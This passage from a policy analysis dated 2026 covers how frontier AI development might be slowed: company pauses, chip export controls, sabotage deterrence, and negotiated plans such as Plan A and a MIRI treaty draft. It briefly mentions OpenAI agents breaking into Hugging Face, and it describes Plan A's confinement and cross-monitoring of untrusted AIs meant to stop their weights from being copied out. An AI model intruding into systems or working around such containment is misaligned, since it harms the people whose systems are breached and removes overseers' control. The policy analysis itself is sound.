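The companies' written rules have moved in the opposite direction from their statements. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In June it offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, but Tech Trenches expected at least one rival to always fail to meet that condition. OpenAI had already stated in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Such a clause lets a company lower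 its safeguards to match its least careful rival, which may have the same clause.

Meta's position has differed from the others'. In mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and cited Meta's own delay of its Muse model over safety and security. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, published an essay that sounded much closer to Amodei's position. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as finding it hard to imagine humans keeping control over AI that improves itself without limits. He wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* noted that he did not say whether Meta was on it.

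The next day Wang defended Meta's record in a second post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduced. He wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for months and that Zuckerberg had called on all developers, including Meta, to use "the vast majority of compute" to serve people and customers rather than to build AI that improves itself. This could limit the speed of AI development if Zuckerberg attached a number to it. Without one, a company can expand its research and still say that most of its chips serve customers.

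According to Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published the *perplexity* of its base models over time and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. It falls as pretraining improves, so published figures would let rivals see roughly how fast each other's pretraining was advancing. They would show less about progress from later training.

### What each company risks by slowing

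An American company that pauses is more likely to lose its lead to another American company than to a Chinese one. Amodei estimates that American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail theirs by more than six to 12 months. A six-week pause can therefore use up much of one company's lead over the next while leaving most of the country's lead over China intact. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

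Anthropic now also answers to shareholders. It raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, and it warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Its shares nevertheless rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise is weak evidence that investors like pauses, since Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus and index funds had to buy the stock that day, but it does show that investors did not see a six-week delay as a disaster.

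Critics distrust the campaign because of its timing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company has an interest in rules that preserve its lead. This doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, but it gives rivals a reason to refuse a slowdown on his terms even if they share his fears.

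OpenAI was not the clear leader in the autumn and had more ground to lose. Altman said in September that it would not go public in 2026, and that a private company could make decisions that don't necessarily serve its business or its shareholders. He said anyone who thought money would keep OpenAI from stopping did not understand the company. The August pause partly supports him, but a pause of several months would be a much harder test because OpenAI constantly competes for customers and researchers. Musk's xAI has a similar problem. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, it raised $20 billion in one funding round to build infrastructure faster. Telling those investors that it now intended to slow down would be awkward.

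Staff can push a company towards restraint because they are hard to replace. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He had left Anthropic before his stock options vested, and his posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Amodei's essay appeared four days later. But this pressure has limits. OpenAI fired three safety employees in the following weeks, as Zvi noted in *AI #189*, and staff whose shares gain value from fast progress have a reason to stay quiet.

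Fear of lawsuits also gives every company a reason to hold back a model that its own testers can't vouch for. A developer that fails to take reasonable care can be liable for the harm it causes, and Amodei wants that to remain true even for companies that comply with a future AI law. But no company could pay for the largest disasters, so the threat of damages is weakest for those.

Competition law makes it harder for the companies to solve the problem among themselves. An agreement between rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel, whatever its purpose. Each company may pause on its own, but a firm mutual promise to pause is legally risky, even though it would remove the fear of losing customers. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. Altman replied that companies shouldn't wait for a law or an exemption. Altman was probably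 right about safety cases and evaluators, which a company can adopt alone, but Amodei has the better argument about a long pause.

By November Amodei was also asking Congress for a law that would let regulators block dangerous training runs and make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. A company that expects such a law gains by slowing down first, because it can show legislators that its preferred rules work and will have less to change when the law takes effect.

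### Washington's answer

President Trump dismissed the September warnings within days. He said that "very negative forces" were describing things that would not happen, that America was ahead of China, and that whoever wins AI wins. David Sacks, who advises him on technology, wrote that if companies truly wanted to slow down, they should do so without asking permission. He thought their request for a legal framework might look like extortion of the public and the political system.

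Neither man tried to stop a company from pausing, so the government didn't override the slowdown. Sacks even told the companies to go ahead. But he offered no help with competition law, so each company could safely decide to pause on its own but not by agreement with the others.

The administration moved somewhat closer to the companies' position on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Amodei says it also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. These measures would make it easier to see what a company is doing, but they don't limit how fast it may train.

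The accord may still matter to a later slowdown because all the main American developers signed it, including Meta and xAI. If one of them pauses and its auditor confirms this, the others will no longer have to rely on its word, though they will still have to decide whether to pause too.

The US government has been willing to hold models back for its own reasons. During the summer, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and Fortune described the government as restricting frontier models and selectively releasing them with few rules. Its objection in September was evidently only to a general slowdown.

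### China's developers

No Chinese developer is known to have paused frontier training in 2026, and the Chinese government is not known to have told any to do so. Alibaba released Qwen4 Max in November, in the same weeks as the new American models.

The official mood in China was hostile. Global Times, a newspaper close to the Chinese government, called Amodei's September plan a Cold War playbook. In an English version that Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newspaper accused him of trying "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The accusation had some basis. Amodei's third step was to seek safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", as he put it in November, and he wants America to keep its lead. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that he was inviting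 China to slow down while it was still behind the United States.

Chinese developers have few reasons of their own to accept a pause. A company several months behind gains customers and prestige by catching up, and an American pause is its best chance to do so. Those that publish their model weights can win users abroad quickly once the best American models stop improving. A Chinese developer that paused alone would lose ground to its Chinese competitors as well as to the Americans. The pressures that produced the American pauses are also weaker in China. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and because Chinese models trail in cyber capabilities, their developers have had less reason to fear their own systems.

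If Chinese models reach the level of GPT-6 Astra next year, their developers will face the dangers that made OpenAI stop, perhaps with less secure systems. A serious accident in China could do more to start a pause there than any American example. But by then, China would already have the capability that a slowdown was meant to postpone.

### The case for moving first

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argued that Chinese developers would then slow down too, because they draw so much on American work. Washington could, for example, require companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and only 20% for research.

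Lifland would go further and have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible. This would gain time and show Beijing that Washington was serious about a deal. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it had to to stay ahead, and would do what it could to slow China down.

A unilateral pause can give Beijing evidence, which a speech can't, that American leaders really think superintelligence is dangerous. Leaders who secretly believed it was safe and only wanted China to stop would be unlikely to give up months of progress themselves. By that standard the pauses of 2026 were weak signals, since a government trying to deceive its rival would happily accept a delay worth two or three days. A pause long enough to impress Beijing would have to use up a noticeable part of the American lead.

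The objection to moving first is that a lead is hard to win back. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the United States would restart with a smaller lead and less time to be careful. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Kokotajlo compares his proposal to nuclear non-proliferation, where the leading power also restrained itself to get a deal, but he points out that AI is far more dangerous to its owner than nuclear weapons are. If American leaders believed this, giving up some of the lead would be a smaller sacrifice, but Trump's reaction in September suggests that he does not believe it.

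In Gan's model, two rules that make the leader's own development safer raise the risk for the world as a whole if the follower keeps racing. One is a monthly ceiling on risk. The other is a waiting period before a new model may take part in research, much like the one Amodei wants Congress to require. Both slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when models are most capable, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous point. Reserving a minimum share of compute for other uses spreads the delay more evenly. The result depends on Gan's illustrative numbers, but it gives a government that moves first a reason to prefer Kokotajlo's compute split to Amodei's waiting period, or at least to start slowing down early.

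Whether the objection succeeds depends mostly on how much time one thinks safety work requires. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period, imposed from January 2027 on every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With a seven-month lead, the United States could accept that delay and stay ahead even if China didn't slow at all. Zvi also thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

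In September, though, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. By his figures, America is rarely more than a year ahead. It could perhaps gain the extra year by slowing to half speed, if Chinese developers depend on American work as heavily as Gan's example assumes. Its lead would then be thin. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years, and no plausible American lead is that long.

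Restraint without a promise works best for short delays with a specific purpose. A company can pause for a few weeks to close security holes or study a frightening model without asking anyone, and it can restart the same day if a rival pulls ahead. But its rivals know this, so they have little reason to count on the pause lasting. A Chinese official deciding whether to slow a national industry for several years would have to assume that American companies might return to full speed within months.

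## Slowdowns forced by chip controls, threats or government orders

Developers may have to slow down even if they don't want to. A government can cut off a rival country's chips, threaten to disable the rival's most advanced project, or order its own companies to stop. A war or an accident could also interrupt work in both countries. Of these, only the chip cut-off has happened on a large scale. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, but it never intended the restrictions to slow its own developers.

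### What the American controls cover

The US controls apply to advanced chips, the machines that make them and some work that Americans do for Chinese chipmakers. When the controls began, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*.

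Washington loosened its controls on chip exports to China in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had by default refused licenses for some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) switched to case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the chips had to pass independent testing in the United States and carried a 25% tariff. To protect American developers, the conditions also barred exports that would reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, and capped shipments to China and Macau at half of what went to customers in the United States.

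Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. Beijing then held back most of the supply. In November around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter mainland China, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia stopped its shipments that month without giving a reason.

On 16 November BIS addressed the renting of chips. Until then, the controls covered selling a chip but not letting someone use it remotely, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could train a model on them in a foreign data centre. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper arguing for tighter controls, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

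Under the new rule, summarised in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The limit applies worldwide, and linked sites are counted together. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until about mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Shipping chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, unless an American company will use them and reports the shipments every month.

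The rule may not survive a challenge in court. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed one. In January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the gap, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its paper in May.

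### Where China gets its chips

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The rental rule therefore targets a much larger source of compute than smuggling, and should be easier to enforce because a data centre has an address and an owner.

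Smugglers have still moved large quantities of chips to China. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress for the first time that smugglers had taken his company's chips to China, according to lawmakers quoted in The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). He did not implicate Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is under investigation in the United States and denies involvement.

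The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) adds that Huang did not know or could not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. This suggests that a government tracing chips through their makers may have to demand sales records rather than rely on executives' memories.

China's own production of AI chips is small because its chipmakers lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and can't make enough of the fast memory the chips need. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output, measured by total processing power, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These percentages exaggerate the difference between the two countries, since Nvidia sells worldwide and Huawei is not China's only chipmaker. Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that if the United States tightened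 its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

### Whether the controls have widened the lead

Chinese developers describe the chip shortage as serious. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge", according to Anthropic. The controls have been in force since 2022, yet China has stayed only about seven months behind on average. The lag might have been shorter without the controls, but nobody can observe that.

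Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers made up for the missing chips by renting chips, smuggling them and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed all three routes. The company would benefit from such a policy, but its explanation fits the record, and Gan's formula roughly estimates how much each route matters.

The lead in months is the settled gap, (v − a) / d, divided by the leader's speed v, which gives (1 − a/v) / d. Here a is again the speed of the follower's own research and d is the monthly rate of copying. Suppose that the lead is now six months and that copying supplies 80% of China's progress, as in Gan's example. Ending all foreign rental and smuggling would remove about 39% of China's forecast compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, China's own research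 would slow by 22%.

| China's own research | Copying from American developers | Lead settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 6.0 months |
| 22% slower | Unchanged | 6.3 months |
| Stopped completely | Unchanged | 7.5 months |
| Unchanged | Half as fast | 12.0 months |
| 22% slower | Half as fast | 12.7 months |

On these assumptions chip controls barely change the lead, because a follower that copies most of what it knows advances as the leader does. If copying supplied only half of China's progress, the same loss of compute would lengthen the lead from 6 months to 7.3. The calculation probably understates how much chips matter, since distillation also takes compute, and compute will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. Still, a lead of 12 months or more seems to depend mainly on stopping distillation and theft.

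Chip controls alone slow only China. They could help bring about a joint slowdown if the United States used its longer lead to go more slowly. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be roughly long enough for Amodei's "extra year or two" of alignment work. But the controls don't make American companies use the lead that way, and each is competing with other American companies that have the same access to chips.

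### Whether the controls backfire

Critics, including Huang, say the controls create the Chinese chip industry they are supposed to hold back. Some officials in Washington reached a similar view in late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms had worked harder on their own chips since the first bans, and that officials thought H200 sales could slow that work without giving up America's lead.

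Beijing's response to the offer counts against this theory. China restricted H200 imports so that its companies would buy domestic chips, even though those companies were short of computing power. Beijing evidently wants to be self-reliant whether or not American companies will sell it chips. Anthropic also notes that Beijing's largest chip programmes began years before the controls. The bans have probably helped Chinese chipmakers by guaranteeing them customers, but lifting the bans this late did little to undo that.

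If the Chinese industry catches up, Washington will lose both a way to slow China and something it could offer in a negotiation. That gives it a reason to make any such offer within the next few years.

Critics also say the controls damage talks with China. Anthropic argues the opposite, that the prospects for working with China on safety are best when America has a large lead. This conflicts with Goldstein and Salib's argument for a truce between equals. Both views may be partly right, since a larger lead could make Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less willing.

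### Threats to disable a rival's project

A country could also try to slow a rival by threatening to sabotage the rival's most advanced AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named this kind of standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that any great power would disable a rival's project rather than let the rival build an AI able to dominate it. If every government expects such sabotage, none gains much by rushing towards superintelligence.

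The argument is partly a prediction that governments will think about sabotage anyway, and partly a proposal to make the standoff safer with known stages of escalation, talks about which kinds of research would provoke a response, and eventually inspections.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim can reliably retaliate against a known attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, because the rival acts before the project succeeds, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme. They added that the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

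That reply deals with retaliation, but a government still needs to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems that do AI research entirely on their own. A company could approach this so gradually that no single step seemed worth a confrontation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can deter, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though Washington has never said exactly what would provoke a response. But taking down a power grid is a single, visible act, while a foreign intelligence service would have to judge how close a company is to recursion by estimating how much of the company's research AI already does.

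A government would also need enough time to react. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, says such a regime assumes that outsiders can detect a certain level of progress and stop it before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. Abecassis argued that recursion might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, which would probably be long enough for a government to react. On Abecassis's timeline, it would have to act well before the line, on much weaker evidence.

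Better security makes threats of sabotage less effective. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most AI companies are poorly protected against foreign states, which helps a rival see what they are doing and interfere. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to fix that weakness. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of military strikes and would be dangerously unstable. Poor security also puts the leader at risk, because a rival could use the same access to steal its model.

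A group at RAND, an American research institute, raised a more basic problem. A country loses its project whether it gives it up voluntarily or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Gan's example suggests that this is only partly true. In that example, a country gets 2.5 if both hold back and 3.2 if it advances alone. If sabotage returns it to joint restraint after it has paid the full cost of advancing, it gets 1.9. Advancing is then better than joint restraint only if the chance of being stopped is below 54%. The prospect of losing the project can therefore be enough to deter a country, as long as both governments believe that sabotage would probably work.

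The RAND critics also feared that bad intelligence could lead one nuclear power to attack another prematurely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that the temptation to attack would exist anyway, but a government that has publicly threatened sabotage also has its credibility to protect, which makes it harder to hold back when the evidence is doubtful.

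Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later split the argument into three steps and gave each a probability, taking the United States as the leader:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

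Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that this dynamic slows AI by at least six months. But by his definition the delay happens at the second step, and the probability of reaching that step is 42%. The 17-percentage-point difference covers cases in which China delays American AI and the United States does not give way, some of which would be wars.

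These numbers are one researcher's judgement, but they help show when sabotage would produce a joint slowdown. If China attacked American projects while advancing its own, only the United States would slow, and Delaney expects Washington to escalate. He thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also limit its own AI in return for American restraint. Fear of sabotage could in principle hold both countries back without such a bargain, but only while both stayed vulnerable, and each would have a strong reason to build defences.

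### Orders from a company's own government

A government can restrain its own developers much more easily than its rival's. However, no US federal law explicitly lets the government stop a company from training a model, which is why Amodei was asking Congress for that power in November. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders first and to provide information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Congress wrote the act to increase production, so a president who used it to halt a training run would probably face a court challenge.

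Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is evidence that Washington can use existing export law to take a leading model off the market. But the suspension delayed the sale of those models, not the development of their successors, which Anthropic released in November. Export controls also do little to restrict chips that an American company buys and uses in the United States to train a model for its own research.

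If Congress did pass a law, chip suppliers would be a convenient place for Washington to apply pressure, because far fewer firms sell advanced chips than use them. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully" (Global Times, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026).

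Beijing can act less formally. When Washington offered the H200, Chinese officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many chips they wanted and what for. The companies that Washington had approved then pulled back from buying after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing thus limited its own developers' computing power during a shortage.

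Beijing did so to make China less dependent on American technology, so the episode is not evidence that it wants slower AI. It does suggest that Chinese leaders could slow frontier training within months if they chose to. They could also reverse the decision quietly. An American law would take longer to pass, but it would be public, and Beijing would see a repeal coming.

Each order of this kind slows only one country. For a joint slowdown, Beijing would have to issue its own, and American regulation would give it a reason to do so only if it shared the fear behind that regulation or expected something in return.

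### A shock to both countries

TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. If an earthquake or a blockade stopped production there, neither the US nor China could quickly replace the lost chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chain is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

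The United States would lose more new compute, because it buys far more of these chips, but it would keep those already in its data centres. At its 2026 rate of production, Huawei would need 25 years to make as much computing power as Nvidia makes in 2026. Huawei would surely expand, but the comparison suggests that a halt would slow the growth of compute in both countries and leave the United States ahead for a long time. A halt would not stop either country from finding better algorithms or using its existing chips more efficiently.

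The cause of the halt would matter as much as the shortage. After an earthquake, both governments would have time to talk and a shared interest in rebuilding. After a Chinese blockade, the United States would treat the remaining chips as a military resource and probably give more of them to its most advanced projects. Delaney adds that if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less far-fetched.

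An AI disaster would slow development through fear rather than by limiting chip supply, so it would slow both countries only if it frightened both. The July break-in at Hugging Face, a small test of this, contributed to several American pauses but to no known Chinese one. A Chinese official could see it as an American failure that called for American precautions. Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss a disaster that did damage in China or involved a Chinese model. Even then, Beijing might conclude that it should control its own systems better, and Washington might worry most about who would repair the damage and restart first.

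### When pressure leads to talks

Past disputes over chips offer some evidence of how Beijing reacts to pressure. In December 2024 the United States tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the same month. China put export controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, after new American tariffs, and on more in October.

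Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Busan and agreed to a truce. China suspended the mineral ban, and the US suspended for a year a rule that extended export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Trump allowed the H200 sales in December. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, and its retaliatory mineral controls helped make Washington back down.

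A bargain was possible because both governments could withdraw their measures quickly and had something to gain by doing so. But what they traded was relief from each other's restrictions. China got legal access to better chips, and neither country promised to develop AI more slowly. Pressure is likely to produce this kind of deal whenever lifting it is the easiest concession.

The truce has not ended retaliation. In June 2026 China put ten American companies on its export control list and restricted government purchases from another 46, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026).

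The reaction in November was milder. China's foreign ministry called the rental rule "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation. Three days after BIS released the rule, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff (2026). The controls had not prevented talks about AI risk, but Washington was not visibly offering to trade them for anything.

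Beijing had its own reasons to be patient. Xi wants stable relations until the party congress next year, and Trump had just helped bring back Huang, an advocate of chip sales to China, as head of Nvidia. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip measure went further.

China has extended its suspension of the mineral ban only until 27 January 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The wider trade truce expires on 10 January. Data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies have until about mid-February to get their licences. Unless the two governments extend the truce again, Beijing will have to decide whether to retaliate before it knows how strictly Washington will enforce the licensing rule.

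## What a negotiated slowdown would require

Unlike the Busan truce, a negotiated slowdown would require each government to hold back its own AI developers and let the other government verify that it had done so. The two most developed proposals are Plan A, which the AI Futures Project wrote as a year-by-year story, and a draft treaty from MIRI.

Plan A and MIRI's proposal differ on what the extra time is for. Plan A lets AI improve until it matches the best human experts, then uses those systems to work on making superintelligence safe. MIRI wants general-purpose AI to stop improving until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

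### Plan A, from 2029 to 2040

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A but speaks only for himself, goes through its terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In Plan A's story, Washington becomes convinced in the late 2020s, after several frightening new models, that it is losing control of AI. Analysts still warn that China would pull ahead if America slowed down alone. In Rodriguez and Cox's interview with Kokotajlo, the president faces this dilemma in 2028 or 2029. The two governments make their deal in 2029.

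The US and China don't trust each other, so the terms would have to work even if both tried to cheat. The terms would start with the few firms that design and make advanced chips. The two governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check that they did. Anyone who wanted to resell the chips would need separate permission.

The governments would also look for the chips that companies already own. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and the governments could trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project expects them to find nearly all of the chips. Every chip, old or new, would then go to a *whitesite*, a licensed and heavily secured data centre that the other country's inspectors can enter. Eventually the chips would carry software that lets either government halt them.

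The blogger hardlyworking1 writes in *Executive summary* that Plan A includes a temporary worldwide halt to new training runs. Companies can keep running their existing models but can't train new ones until long negotiations have produced common rules. So the deal starts as a pause and becomes a slowdown after the rules are agreed.

In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba speed up development again under a shared ceiling on model capability, which the US and Chinese governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies must publish the research behind their models, so that any company with as much compute could build a comparable one. But after 2030, large companies are barred from training new open-weight models, because a developer can't enforce safeguards on a model that other people run on their own machines.

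The AI Futures Project predicts that under these rules about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. Other countries wouldn't get much of a vote, but would agree to follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

In the mid-2030s the ceiling on AI capability stops rising, at about the level of the best human experts. Plan A doesn't assume that these systems are trustworthy, so it relies on confining them. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything the systems do. Billions of copies of the systems work on alignment under these conditions.

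In the scenario, if researchers are very sure around 2040 that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander describes about ten years of work at expert level, but the scenario's dates leave only about five. He also says that the last step is quick for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

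His main reason for not stretching out the earlier stages is that agreements break down over time. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended its participation, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also let people train dangerous models on ever smaller machines. *Introduction for and reactions to plan a* quotes a passage in which the AI Futures Project itself gives the deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening before 2040.

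Some readers wanted a longer delay. The AI Futures Project, which had sketched a stricter alternative called Plan S, replied that it might be better than Plan A. One reader who had worked on the project preferred to let algorithms improve but severely restrict the supply of chips, which he thought could often gain 15 to 30 years.

### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted the articles of a treaty led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They don't expect anyone to sign it soon. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which require little of governments, and adding restrictions as political support grows.

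The full agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run can use. It sets a separate limit for *post-training*, the further training of an existing model.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
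| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025, used about three times the training compute the draft allows. Companies could keep running the 50 to 100 larger models that existed by then, but could modify them only slightly.

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it under monitoring at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. With that many chips, a developer could reach the threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Companies would still own their chips, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

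Scher and colleagues also considered a gradual version of this step, in which countries declare clusters of more than 100,000 chips within ten days and those of more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. That would give inspectors time to build their capacity, but also give a cheating government more time to hide smaller clusters.

Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips. Most of those chips come from Taiwan, whose status is one of the worst disputes between the United States and China. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan doesn't belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

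Better algorithms would quickly weaken a compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years 16 H100s could train in a week a model that would take them two years today. To enforce the limit, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong and may be impossible.

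The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans research on ways to train AI outside monitored sites and on the design of better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, stays legal. Developers who train models between the two thresholds may use only methods from an approved list.

An agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Members of the agreement would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, and could impose sanctions on them. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could disrupt the project.

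The draft suited 2025 better than it suits today. It warns that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train. If Amodei is right that AI already speeds up work on its successors, governments that signed the draft next year would probably have to restrict the use of some existing models, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

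### Where the two plans differ

| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
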